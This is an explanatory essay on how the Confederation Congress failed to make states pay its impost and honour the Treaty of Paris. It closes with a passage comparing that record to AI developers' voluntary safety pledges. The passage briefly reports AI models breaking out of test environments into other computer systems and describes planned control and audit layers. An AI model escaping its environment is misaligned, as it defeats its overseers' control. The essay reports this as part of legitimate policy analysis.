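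Congress sent some of its members to plead with Rhode Island. Not far out of Philadelphia, one of them mentioned a letter reporting that Virginia had repealed its consent to the impost. The party turned back, found other letters confirming the news, and gave up. *Ratification of the Constitution by the States* calls Rhode Island the only state to reject the impost. No other state rejected it outright, but after Virginia's repeal, Rhode Island's approval would no longer have been enough.

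Congress formally censured Howell for writing in a private letter that American loans were doing well in Europe. Only the Rhode Island delegates voted against the censure, and his own legislature vindicated him. Howell had a fair point about the loans in 1782, since money from Holland kept arriving for more than two years. But he used the loans as a reason to do without the revenue that would eventually have to repay them.

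Politicians who wanted a stronger Congress worried that peace would remove their best argument. Gouverneur Morris, assistant to the finance chief Robert Morris, had described a foreign war as "that great friend to sovereign authority". In early 1783 he and others tried to use the unpaid army camped at Newburgh, New York, hoping that the soldiers and the bondholders together would frighten the states into granting federal taxes. The army stayed quiet, and Congress went back to asking the states for money.

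### The impost of 1783

The second request, on 18 April 1783, made more concessions. It proposed fixed duties on goods such as rum, wine, tea and sugar, and 5 percent on everything else. CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024) prints the terms. Congress could use the money only to pay the war debt and could collect it for no more than twenty-five years. Each state would appoint the collectors within its borders, but only Congress could dismiss them.

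This compromise addressed an old disagreement. Madison reported in 1781 that some delegates thought the states would never let Congress collect a tax inside their borders. Others feared that the states would keep diverting the money to their own needs if they controlled the collectors.

Congress also asked the states to raise another $1.5 million a year for the debt through taxes of their own choosing. No part of the plan would take effect until every state had accepted all of it, and after that no state could withdraw on its own. The first condition protected each state from paying while others did not, and the second gave creditors some assurance that the revenue would last, but together they made the plan very hard to start.

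Nearly three years later, the committee that reported on 15 February 1786 found the states in the following positions:

- New Hampshire, Massachusetts, Connecticut, New Jersey, Virginia, North Carolina and South Carolina had granted the impost in a usable form.
- Pennsylvania and Delaware had granted it, but only on condition that every other state accepted the whole plan, including the additional taxes.
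- Rhode Island had passed an act too different from the plan to count.
- Maryland had agreed only to the 1781 version.
- New York and Georgia had done nothing.

Rhode Island's act shows how a state could appear to agree while keeping nearly all the money. According to a report by the Secretary of Congress, in Documenting the American South, the state would have appointed its own collectors and made them answerable only to its legislature. It would have sent Congress $8,000 a year for the foreign debt and spent the rest on interest owed to its own residents.

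The committee found that requisitions brought in money irregularly and unpredictably, and were "so evidently unproductive" that Congress could no longer rely on them. It thought that continuing to do so would endanger the peace of the union. Congress adopted the report and asked the states to let the impost begin without waiting for the additional taxes, though all thirteen still had to accept that part of the plan. Congress also kept making requisitions because it had no other regular source of income, and that August it voted the largest since 1781.

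### New Jersey stops paying

On 20 February 1786, five days after the report, the New Jersey Assembly voted thirty-two to three not to comply with the requisition of the previous September. New Jersey had granted the impost in June 1783, among the first states to do so. It now refused to keep paying requisitions while New York held up the impost. Congress sent a committee of three to reason with the legislature.

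New Jersey also had a grievance about the debt. Its citizens held more than twice the state's supposed share, and the state had been paying them interest in its own paper money. Ferguson notes that New Jersey felt justified in refusing Congress coin while it was paying this interest, and that it declared its first duty to be to its own citizens.

New Jersey's refusal to pay resembled a strike more than ordinary free-riding. But it hurt Congress, which already supported the impost, and did no direct harm to New York, which could keep collecting its own duties whether or not New Jersey paid. So the threat put very little pressure on New York to change its policy, as New Jersey wanted.

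### New York's terms

Within weeks of the report, most of the remaining states had agreed to the impost. Jay wrote in *To John Adams from John Jay, 7 April 1786* that, by reliable though unofficial accounts, every state except New York had now granted it, and that certain members of Congress had encouraged the opposition there.

On 4 May, New York passed an act that, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 18*, approved an impost but did not let Congress collect or enforce it. New York would control the customs officers, and merchants could pay the duty in the state's new paper money, which foreign creditors would not accept.

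Congress decided it could not accept New York's special terms, because other states would then withdraw their consent. It asked Governor George Clinton to recall the legislature, but he replied that he could do so only in an emergency. In 1787 the New York assembly again refused to grant the impost on Congress's terms, though it suggested a general convention to amend the Articles.

New York had strong reasons to refuse. It had agreed to the first impost in March 1781, while the British held its port, and withdrew its consent in March 1783 as the war ended. CSAC's *N.Y. Chronology* (2023) dates the state's own impost to March 1784, four months after the British left. *Impost Begat Convention* (2018) treats the dispute as one over whether the nation or the state would tax New York harbor's trade. Merchants can usually pass at least part of a duty on to customers, so people in New Jersey who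 bought goods landed in New York probably helped fund New York's government.

A national impost would have spread New York's import revenue across the union. Without one, the state kept all of the money but bore only part of the damage when Congress failed to pay France. New York had also taken over national bonds from its citizens, so they needed a national tax less than bondholders elsewhere did.

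Even if New York had accepted all of Congress's terms, the impost would not have started. Ferguson points out that people at the time were mistaken in thinking New York was the only obstacle, because Pennsylvania's grant still depended on every state accepting the additional taxes, and few had. Congress sent James Monroe and Rufus King to ask the Pennsylvania legislature to drop the condition. It refused because the state's own import duties helped pay interest to Pennsylvanians who held national bonds, and it did not want to give up that revenue until it was sure Congress would have enough to pay them.

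### How unanimity turned one refusal into a veto

Every state legislature had to consent to a new power, so Congress could not collect a tax of its own until the last state agreed. By spring 1786 twelve states had agreed in some form, and the thirteenth could demand almost any concession in return for its consent. Congress could not grant one, because each of the twelve had agreed on the understanding that all would be treated alike.

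To see how demanding the rule was, suppose for illustration that each state has a 90 percent chance of agreeing and decides independently. All thirteen will agree only about 25 percent of the time. At least eleven will agree 87 percent of the time, and at least nine, the number Congress needed for its own major decisions, more than 99 percent of the time. Real states did not decide independently. They watched one another and made their agreement conditional on what other states decided, as Pennsylvania and Delaware did.

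Blocking the impost, as New York did, also broke no promise, because the Articles did not oblige any state to agree to a new tax. Even a court with full power to enforce the Articles could not have ordered New York to accept it. New Jersey, by contrast, violated a duty when it refused to pay its requisition, because the Articles obliged the states to pay requisitions.

In the summer of 1786 Congress considered changing the rule. According to CSAC's *Amendments to the Articles of Confederation Proposed by a Grand Committee* (2024), some members wanted to call a convention, but the majority insisted that Congress propose amendments itself. According to Ferguson, the committee's report of 7 August suggested, among other things, that a revenue plan should bind every state once eleven had ratified it. The committee also suggested that if most states met a requisition, Congress should be able to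 collect taxes in the others. Any such amendment would itself have needed the consent of all thirteen states.

Also that August, a committee suggested the opposite approach of dividing the domestic debt among the states and letting each pay off its share. Ferguson thought this very practical, but the foreign loans would still have had to be paid in coin.

### Shays' Rebellion as a shared emergency

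Later that month armed men in western Massachusetts began to close the courts. Ferguson blames the state's heavy taxes, which went to pay its own debt on terms generous to its creditors. On 29 August a crowd stopped the court at Northampton from acting against debtors, and in September Daniel Shays, a veteran of the Revolutionary War, led another crowd at Springfield.

Springfield also had a federal arsenal, which held seven thousand guns, along with bayonets, artillery and gunpowder, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Shays Rebellion*. If the rebels had captured it, they could have armed a force larger than anything Congress had. In late September Henry Knox, the Secretary at War, asked for federal troops. *Reacting to Rebellion* (Dougherty, 2000) recounts that Congress saw the rising as a grave national threat. The rising therefore tested whether the states would support Congress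 when its own property and the authority of a state government were both in danger.

In October Congress voted to triple its army. A letter of 21 October in Papers of the War Department's *New York State Archives* enclosed the act, which set the new strength at 2,040 men below the rank of officer. Congress depended on the states for both recruits and the money to pay them. Fewer than a hundred men enlisted, according to a history textbook from Macmillan, and the states sent little money.

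Governor James Bowdoin of Massachusetts then raised some 3,000 men with money from wealthy Boston merchants. They had much more at stake than a taxpayer in Georgia, because they feared disorder close to home and, by Ferguson's account, merchants held most of the state debt that the protesters wanted to reduce. Private benefit could therefore explain why they paid when the states did not, although they may also have felt a duty to defend their government.

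On 25 January 1787 Shays' men marched on the arsenal. The small force guarding it drove them off with cannon, and Bowdoin's troops later dispersed them at Petersham.

Cain and Dougherty conclude that the states could have afforded a national army but withheld the money, even though putting down the rebellion was in their common interest. They argue that the same problems "result from voluntary requisition systems in general", not only from the wording of the Articles. Even an immediate threat to a federal arsenal produced hardly any recruits, which supports their conclusion about the rebellion. Their more general claim depends on their theory of why states free-ride, because one episode cannot establish how every voluntary system behaves.

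The rebellion is also an imperfect test, because the other states may not have seen it as their emergency. Pencak, in *The Fine Theoretic Government of Massachusetts Is Prostrated to the Earth*, argues that few rebellions have ended so effectively or with so little bloodshed. Four rebels died at Springfield, and a single round of cannon fire scattered the rest. A legislature in Virginia or Georgia could reasonably have guessed in October that Massachusetts would manage by itself, as it did.

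## Why could Congress not make the states honour the Treaty of Paris?

Congress had the sole right to make treaties, but the states controlled most of the means of carrying them out. In the Treaty of Paris, signed on 3 September 1783 to end the Revolutionary War, Congress's envoys promised that British merchants could collect their old debts in America. The merchants had to sue in state courts, under state laws. When legislatures passed laws that blocked collection, Congress had no court of its own to hear the merchants and no way to punish the states. Britain retaliated by keeping its garrisons in a string of forts on American soil, mostly around the Great Lakes, which harmed the whole union.

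States that blocked the collection of debts owed to British creditors broke a promise that Congress had made to a foreign power on their behalf, whereas ignoring a requisition broke a promise to the other states. Congress therefore had to answer to Britain for state laws it had not passed and could not repeal.

### What the two sides promised

Four articles of the treaty caused most of the trouble. The table summarises them, based on the text in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Definitive Peace Treaty between the United States and Great Britain*.

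| Article | Promise | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Creditors on either side would meet "no lawful impediment" to recovering old debts at full value in sterling | In America, the state legislatures and courts |
| 5 | Congress would "earnestly recommend" that the states return confiscated property | Congress, which only had to ask |
| 6 | There would be no more confiscations, and no prosecutions of people for the part they had taken in the war | The states |
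| 7 | Britain would withdraw its forces "with all convenient speed", without carrying away enslaved people or other American property | The British government |

Article 5 of the treaty offered little to the Loyalists, the colonists who had sided with Britain. A state that refused to return a Loyalist's farm broke no promise, because Congress had agreed only to recommend that states return confiscated property. The article's only firm obligation protected people with a lawful claim on confiscated land, such as a creditor of the former owner. Some of the later disappointment in Britain therefore came from the treaty's own terms.

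Article 7 set no date for the British withdrawal. The treaty did not make the withdrawal and the payment of debts conditional on each other, though both governments later behaved as if it had.

The difference between a request and a duty could matter little to a state legislature. On 26 March 1784, South Carolina's legislature cited Congress's recommendation and restored unsold estates to a long list of people, charging many of them 12 percent of the value. This fulfilled much of the request in article 5 of the treaty. On the same day, the legislature broke a requirement of article 4 by passing an ordinance that stopped creditors from suing for old debts. *The Diplomatic Correspondence of the United States of America*, a U.S. Department of State collection printed in 1833, contains both laws in full.

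### How the states broke the treaty

The South Carolina ordinance covered debts that Americans had contracted before 26 February 1782. Creditors could not sue until 1785, and then only for recent interest. They could claim the principal in four yearly instalments, from January 1786 to January 1789. According to British merchants, the state passed another law in October 1785, shortly before the first instalment fell due. It let debtors pay in land, which creditors had to accept at three-quarters of its appraised value, so a debtor could settle £100 with land appraised at £133. The merchants feared getting tracts near the frontier that would sell for less than a tenth of the appraisal, leaving the creditor with at most about £13.

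Virginia kept its wartime laws against British creditors in force. During the war, Virginia and Maryland had also let people who owed money to British merchants pay it into the state treasury instead, in paper money. By the merchants' figures, Virginians paid in £273,554 between 1778 and 1780, in paper worth £15,044 in coin, or about £5.50 for every £100 of debt. About 44 percent of the money came in during April and May 1780, when the paper had fallen to a sixtieth of its face value. John Jay, Congress's Secretary for Foreign Affairs, thought a British creditor could ignore these payments and sue the debtor again. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled the same way for Virginia in *Ware v. Hylton* in 1796.

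Some laws applied to all creditors, not only the British. Pennsylvania's act of March 1783 let any creditor win a judgment on an old debt, but made the creditor wait more than a year to collect the principal. The legislature explained that gold and silver had become too scarce for honest debtors to pay. In December 1784 it spread such payments over three years, but exempted money due to British subjects before 4 July 1776. The exemption repaired most of the breach, but did not cover British debts that had fallen due in the second half of 1776.

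Massachusetts came closest to asking Congress for permission. In November 1784 it told its courts to delay judgment on the interest on debts that had built up during the war, and asked Congress whether the treaty covered it. If Congress said yes, the courts were to award the interest without a new lawsuit. The merchants put eight years' interest at 40 percent of the principal.

New York's Trespass Act of March 1783 let residents who had fled the British invasion sue anyone who had occupied or damaged their property while the British held New York City. Defendants could not plead that the British army had authorised their actions. In May 1784, after both countries had ratified the treaty, the state also barred for life whole classes of Loyalists from voting or holding office.

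### What a state court could do about it

Elizabeth Rutgers had fled the city and left behind a brewery. Two British merchants took it over with the army's permission, and after the war she used the Trespass Act to sue their agent, Joshua Waddington, for £8,000 in rent. She had an excellent case under the plain words of the act.

According to the Journal of the American Revolution's *Rutgers v. Waddington* (2016), Hamilton defended Waddington with two arguments. The first was that the law of nations, including the rules of war, was part of the English common law that New York's constitution had adopted, and that it took priority over the statute. The second was that the peace treaty itself barred the claim. An encyclopedia entry, *Rutgers v. Waddington (New York Mayor's Court, 1784)*, describes this as the first reported case in which a lawyer attacked a state act for violating a treaty of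 the United States.

Mayor James Duane gave the court's decision on 17 August 1784. Waddington owed rent for the period up to April 1780, when a civilian official had authorised the merchants to use the brewery, but not for the following three years, when they had held it under the military command. Rutgers received £791, about a tenth of what she had asked for, according to the American Revolution Institute's catalogue entry for *Arguments and judgment of the Mayor's court of the city of New-York*.

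In *Rutgers v. Waddington* (1784), the court applied the law of nations to one dispute, which helped Waddington but left the Trespass Act in place for the next defendant. Rutgers could hardly have collected rent under the act if the court had struck it down, and in October 1786 Jay described it as still in force. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Rutgers v. Waddington, 1784* therefore overstates the ruling when it credits the case with establishing that a state law in conflict with a treaty is void.

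Even this modest ruling caused an outcry. A public meeting appointed a committee to warn the people of the state about it, and CSAC reprints the committee's appeal as *An Address from the Committee* (2025). The legislature also censured the court. A state judge who tried to uphold the treaty had to face the politicians who had passed the law, and Congress could not protect him.

### The forts and the debts

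In London, Adams demanded that Britain withdraw at once from seven forts that its troops still held: Oswegatchie, Oswego, Niagara, Presque Isle, Sandusky, Detroit and Michilimackinac. He made the demand in *A Memorial to the Marquis of Carmarthen on the Frontier Posts*, dated 30 November 1785.

Carmarthen, the British foreign secretary, agreed in his reply of 28 February 1786 that article 7 plainly required Britain to leave. But article 4 was just as plain, he wrote, and Americans had paid it little attention. He wrote that it would be "the height of folly" to hold one side strictly to its word while the other broke its own whenever it liked. Britain would do its part once America showed "a real determination" to do the same. He enclosed a state-by-state list of grievances. Merchants who had traded with Virginia, Maryland and North Carolina reported that property and debts worth more than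 £3 million had been left in America in 1777.

Adams advised Congress to repeal every law that conflicted with the treaty and leave debtors to argue their cases in court, where he expected juries to refuse to award interest for the war years. He raised the subject with Carmarthen in June. According to the Columbia University catalogue's summary of a letter from Adams, Carmarthen accepted that interest should not run during the war, but pointed out that many contracts expressly required it. Adams answered that nobody signing those contracts had expected Parliament to drive the colonies out of the empire and forbid all dealings with them.

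### Jay's report on who broke the treaty first

Congress asked Jay to examine Carmarthen's charges, and he first had to find out what the states had enacted. Congress could count requisition payments, but it had no comparable record of state laws. Several governors sent Jay copies during the summer of 1786, but when he reported on 13 October he still had none from North Carolina or Georgia and had not been able to obtain South Carolina's law on paying debts in land. He suggested that Congress buy every state's new acts.

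In the report, which the U.S. Department of State collection prints at length, Jay first reasoned that a ratified treaty bound the whole nation without any state's consent, because the states had given Congress alone the power to make treaties. He argued that no state legislature could decide what the treaty meant, since the same article might then mean one thing in New Hampshire, another in New York, and something else in Georgia. He said courts should settle any doubts case by case.

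He then reviewed the British list and rejected much of it. New York's 1782 act on debts had never applied to British creditors. A Virginia proclamation, which the merchants said had expelled their agents, was aimed at Loyalists who had left the state or fought against it. South Carolina had been free to show Loyalists as much or as little mercy as it chose. But he upheld the main charges. The debt laws of South Carolina, Pennsylvania and Virginia violated article 4, and so did the Massachusetts resolution, although he praised its fairness. New York's Trespass Act violated article 6, and he believed no other country had ever passed a similar law.

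Britain had broken article 7 too. When its army left New York City on 25 November 1783, it took with it people who had escaped from slavery after British promises of freedom. Jay agreed that this violated the treaty, but he thought returning them would have been "cruelly perfidious". He asked what the world would say of France if it encouraged American captives in Algiers to run away, then gave them back to their masters when peace came. He believed Britain should keep its word to the people it had freed and pay their former owners.

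Jay found that the United States had violated the treaty before Britain did. Pennsylvania's debt law and New York's Trespass Act dated from March 1783, eight months before the British evacuation. Britain did not have to give up the forts until both sides had ratified the treaty, which Congress did on 14 January 1784 and Britain on 9 April. The states were already violating it by then, so Jay concluded that Britain was not to blame for holding the forts until America stopped its violations.

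The dates are less decisive than Jay suggested. Both March laws came after the preliminary peace terms of November 1782 but before the final treaty. If the treaty bound nobody until ratification, neither those laws nor the evacuation of November 1783 violated it. The two sides' breaches would then have begun at almost the same time, in the spring of 1784, when state laws still blocked debt collection and British troops still held the forts. Jay's stronger argument, in *To John Adams from John Jay, 1 November 1786*, was that whichever date one chose for the treaty taking effect, at least one state had violated it every day since.

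Jay had helped negotiate the treaty and wanted a stronger national government, so he had reasons to read it strictly. But he was conceding Britain's case in a dispute he was supposed to be winning, and he knew parts of the report would be unpopular.

### Congress appeals to the states

Congress appointed a committee on the report within three days, but on 17 January 1787 Jay told Adams that too few members had attended since 3 November to do business. According to the Adams Papers editors at the Massachusetts Historical Society, Congress resolved on 21 March that state legislatures had no right to interpret or obstruct a national treaty, and called on them to repeal every act that did so. On 13 April it approved a letter urging the states to comply.

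Jay recommended that each state pass one short act repealing whatever in its laws conflicted with the treaty, without listing the laws. Its courts would then decide each case by the treaty. A legislature could do this without admitting that any particular law had been a breach, and nobody would have to argue over which laws to include. The plan would also have given judges like Duane the clear authority they had lacked, but the same legislatures that had passed the offending laws would have had to vote for it.

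Several states did remove their obstacles to the treaty, as Jay informed Adams on 31 July. On 24 September, nearly nineteen months after Carmarthen's letter, Adams gave him a memorial describing these steps and proposing talks on compensation for the slaves and other property the British had taken.

Virginia had set conditions for repealing its laws against British debts long before Congress made its appeal. In 1783 a Virginian, Thomas Walke, had gone to New York to recover people he claimed as slaves, and the British commander had refused to hand them over. In June 1784 the assembly resolved to withhold its full cooperation with the treaty while Congress protested to London. It would repeal the laws once Britain had made amends or Congress judged repeal "indispensably necessary". Even then, Virginians would pay at a time and in a manner that suited the state's exhausted finances. The resolution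 interfered with Congress's power over treaties, although the assembly insisted that it had no wish to do so.

Congress might have been able to meet Virginia's second condition by resolution. Jay's draft, which said that all such laws "ought to be forthwith repealed", comes close to a finding that repeal was necessary. But Virginia would decide whether this condition, too, had been met.

### A local gain and a shared penalty

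Each state that blocked the collection of British debts benefited its own residents. Virginia's planters kept money they owed in Britain, and the refugees who returned to New York City could sue for several years' rent. British merchants, like Congress's foreign lenders, had no vote in state elections. South Carolina's debtors had little reason to worry about who held Detroit, because the harm fell elsewhere: three of the seven forts were in what is now New York State, and the others were further west.

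New York suffered directly from the occupation of Niagara and Oswego, but the gains from breaking the treaty and the losses from the occupation fell on different New Yorkers. The Trespass Act rewarded people who had owned property in the city, while the forts mattered most to those who hoped to settle or trade in the west of the state.

Jay warned that the United States would have to answer for each of its members, so any one state could "involve the whole confederacy in difficulties and war". Britain had no practical way to retaliate only against the states at fault, and it kept the places its troops already occupied, whichever states that hurt.

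This form of penalty also weakened the case for obeying. A state that paid its requisition at least gave Congress more to spend, but one that repealed its debt laws might gain nothing. Carmarthen had framed his offer as a demand on "America" as a whole, so Britain could go on pointing to the states that had not repealed theirs. A legislature would have had to disappoint its own debtors in the hope that twelve others would do the same.

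Britain and Virginia were each waiting for the other to comply first. Two governments in that position can usually strike a bargain, for instance by agreeing to act on the same day. Congress could not offer such a bargain with any confidence. It could promise that American courts would open to British creditors by a certain date, as it had in 1783, but it could not make the states open them.

### Would Britain have kept the forts anyway?

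If Britain meant to keep the western forts whatever the states did, the states' violations harmed the union less than Jay thought. Some evidence suggests it did. Britain left New York City before either side had ratified the treaty, yet it stayed in the forts. Carmarthen's handling of his reply also looks a little convenient. Adams reported in *From John Adams to John Jay, 27 February 1786* that Carmarthen said he had drafted an answer but held it back to collect all the state laws on debts.

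Britain's occupation of the forts also outlasted the Confederation. In *The Jay Treaty 1794*, Britain promised again to leave them, by June 1796. By 1794, the new Constitution, which bound state judges to follow treaties, had been in force for five years. If unfriendly state laws had been Britain's only reason for staying, it would probably have begun to leave sooner.

But the debts were more than an excuse. The merchants had lost real money and had taken their case to Carmarthen, and many of their claims were still unsettled in 1794, so the later delay does not show that Britain never cared about the debts. Carmarthen seemed sincerely pleased when Adams showed him the resolutions of March 1787, but this committed him to nothing, and the garrisons stayed.

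Britain probably had its own reasons for keeping the forts, and would have been slow to leave even if every state had fully honoured the treaty. The states' laws gave it a respectable argument for staying, which Congress's own foreign secretary accepted. Congress could not test Carmarthen's word by opening every American court to British creditors and then asking for the forts again, because the thirteen state legislatures controlled whether the courts were opened.

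## How far have AI developers kept the safety promises they made to governments?

By the end of 2024, there was public evidence that companies had kept about half of the safety promises they made to the White House. Most of the best-known developers have published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul in 2024, but outsiders have few ways to check whether the developers follow them. It is too early to judge the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, because its first deadlines fall on 31 December.

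Outsiders have to rely mainly on what the companies choose to publish to check whether they kept these promises, whereas the Board of Treasury could check whether states met their requisitions by counting the money they paid.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first of these promises in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

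The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight commitments by AI companies. The companies promised to have testers attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They promised to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies would also reward outsiders for reporting flaws, make AI-generated audio and video recognisable, and publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each major new model. In two looser commitments, they promised to prioritise research on social harms such as bias and to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

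Where the July version of the promises mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. A company whose models remained less powerful than the leader's could read much of the pledge as not applying to it. When more companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

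The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. In the meantime, no federal agency had the job of checking whether the companies complied.

### What the public record showed

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its own published documents, gathered up to 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

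Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so 76 percent is lower than it sounds. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the pledge. For instance, it is hard to decide when a company has done enough to "advance privacy".

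The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Anthropic had 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

The companies that train the most capable models scored higher than the overall average. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged about 77 percent. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association. The ten non-members averaged 41 percent, but many of them mainly use or adapt other companies' models, so parts of the pledge suited them poorly. xAI never signed the 2023 commitments, so it has no score.

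The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, had published no adequate evidence on any of the three indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, and no company met all three. Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9 percent in one place, but that cannot be right, because the average would be only 21 percent even if all five companies that scored any points had met two indicators.

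### What a zero means

A company could score zero and still have kept its promise, because the researchers gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. The main exception was the sixth, on model reports. The first also called for companies to disclose their red-teaming procedures in those reports. A company could have secured its model weights carefully and scored zero because it did not publish how. It might have had a good reason to withhold this, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief.

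Companies sometimes run safety tests without publishing the results. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, mention reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tested its models' ability to self-replicate and carry out cyberattacks, but had not disclosed the evaluations. DeepSeek did not sign the White House pledge, but a signatory that did the same would have earned no credit under Wang's rules.

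Some scores are also too generous. The commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images scored highest, at 92 percent, but eight of the sixteen companies received full credit because they made no models that produce audio or images. Excluding those eight from this commitment's score would lower the overall average from 53 to about 50 percent, on the study's figures. All sixteen companies also earned a point for joining a safety forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body. Meta earned its point on protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

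A point also does not show that the pledge changed what a company did. The company may have been doing the same thing before it signed, or may have started for its own reasons. The seven original signatories scored 69 percent, against 45 percent for the September group, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's ordinary business practices fitted the pledge better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did because of it.

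An earlier, simpler check had broadly similar results. A year after the first seven companies signed, MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the companies had made progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but there was less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and reporting to the public.

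### More testing by the government, less of it in public

At least one of the low scores from 2024 is now out of date. Only OpenAI and Anthropic then earned the point for sharing non-public safety information with the government, because they had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test their models directly. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements with CAISI, the institute's successor, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements allow the government to evaluate models before release. xAI was not one of the sixteen signatories, so by Wang and colleagues' standard the number of signatories with this point would rise from two to four.

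A testing agreement shows that the government can examine a model, but not what it found or what the company did next. The public may learn less about this as testing expands. In August 2026 the Trump administration told a handful of companies that it would not publish its new framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Keeping the framework unpublished also leaves researchers without a public standard for scoring the companies that do take part.

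### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024 sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Four more signed later.

Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its most powerful models. The company would also set thresholds for severe risk and, in the words of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), "ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, stressed that the companies had agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated".

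Whether a company published a framework is easy to check. According to Wildeford's list, five companies did so around the Paris summit of February 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had theirs. At least eight of the 20 signatories have therefore published, and the number is probably higher, because others may have published at other times. So many companies published around the summit that the date probably hurried some of them, even though nobody could penalise companies for missing it.

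The number of published frameworks is also weaker evidence of kept promises now than it was in 2025. Zhang and colleagues explain that a California law has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it since 1 January 2026. A company that publishes one today may be doing so only because the law requires it.

The promise not to deploy a dangerous model is much harder to assess because the company chooses the threshold, tests whether a model has reached it, and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Outsiders would clearly see a breach only if a company announced that a model had crossed the threshold, admitted that its safeguards fell short, and released the model anyway. Virginia could similarly have reported full payment every year if Congress had let it choose its own quota and count its own payments.

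The Seoul text addresses accountability mostly within the company. Signatories agreed to keep their promises by "developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and giving people the responsibility and resources to carry them out. They also agreed to be suitably transparent to outsiders, including governments. The text gives no outsider the power to overrule a company's judgement about its own model.

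Chinese companies have made comparable promises at home. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, according to Zhang and colleagues. They pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. Unlike the companies that signed at the White House, Chinese developers were already legally required to register many public-facing models with a regulator and pass a security assessment.

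### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, were not among the signatories.

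The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models got into computer systems outside their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had reported four such incidents and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed others. The accord consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. It describes four layers of checks within or around each company, but the companies did not agree on dates for these checks until December.

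| Layer | Its task | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
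| External auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

It is unclear how firm a promise the companies made. In Mascellino's paraphrase, developers "should" establish the four layers, which sounds like advice, but he also reports that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not they later became law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, write that the companies "would" implement them. The choice of verb can matter a good deal, as it did in the Treaty of Paris's article on Loyalist property, but no court interprets the accord, so the question may never need an answer.

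Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* points out that the signatories had no deadline in September and that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Under the accord's four layers, information also goes only upwards within the company. An auditor who finds that a model can escape its controls reports this to a committee of the company's own directors. The layers do not require the committee to tell the government or the public, and they give no one outside the company the power to act if the directors do nothing.

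The accord creates no legal duty, so it has less legal force than even the Articles of Confederation. Trump called it "morally binding", and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him as saying, "It's almost like a constitution, in a way".

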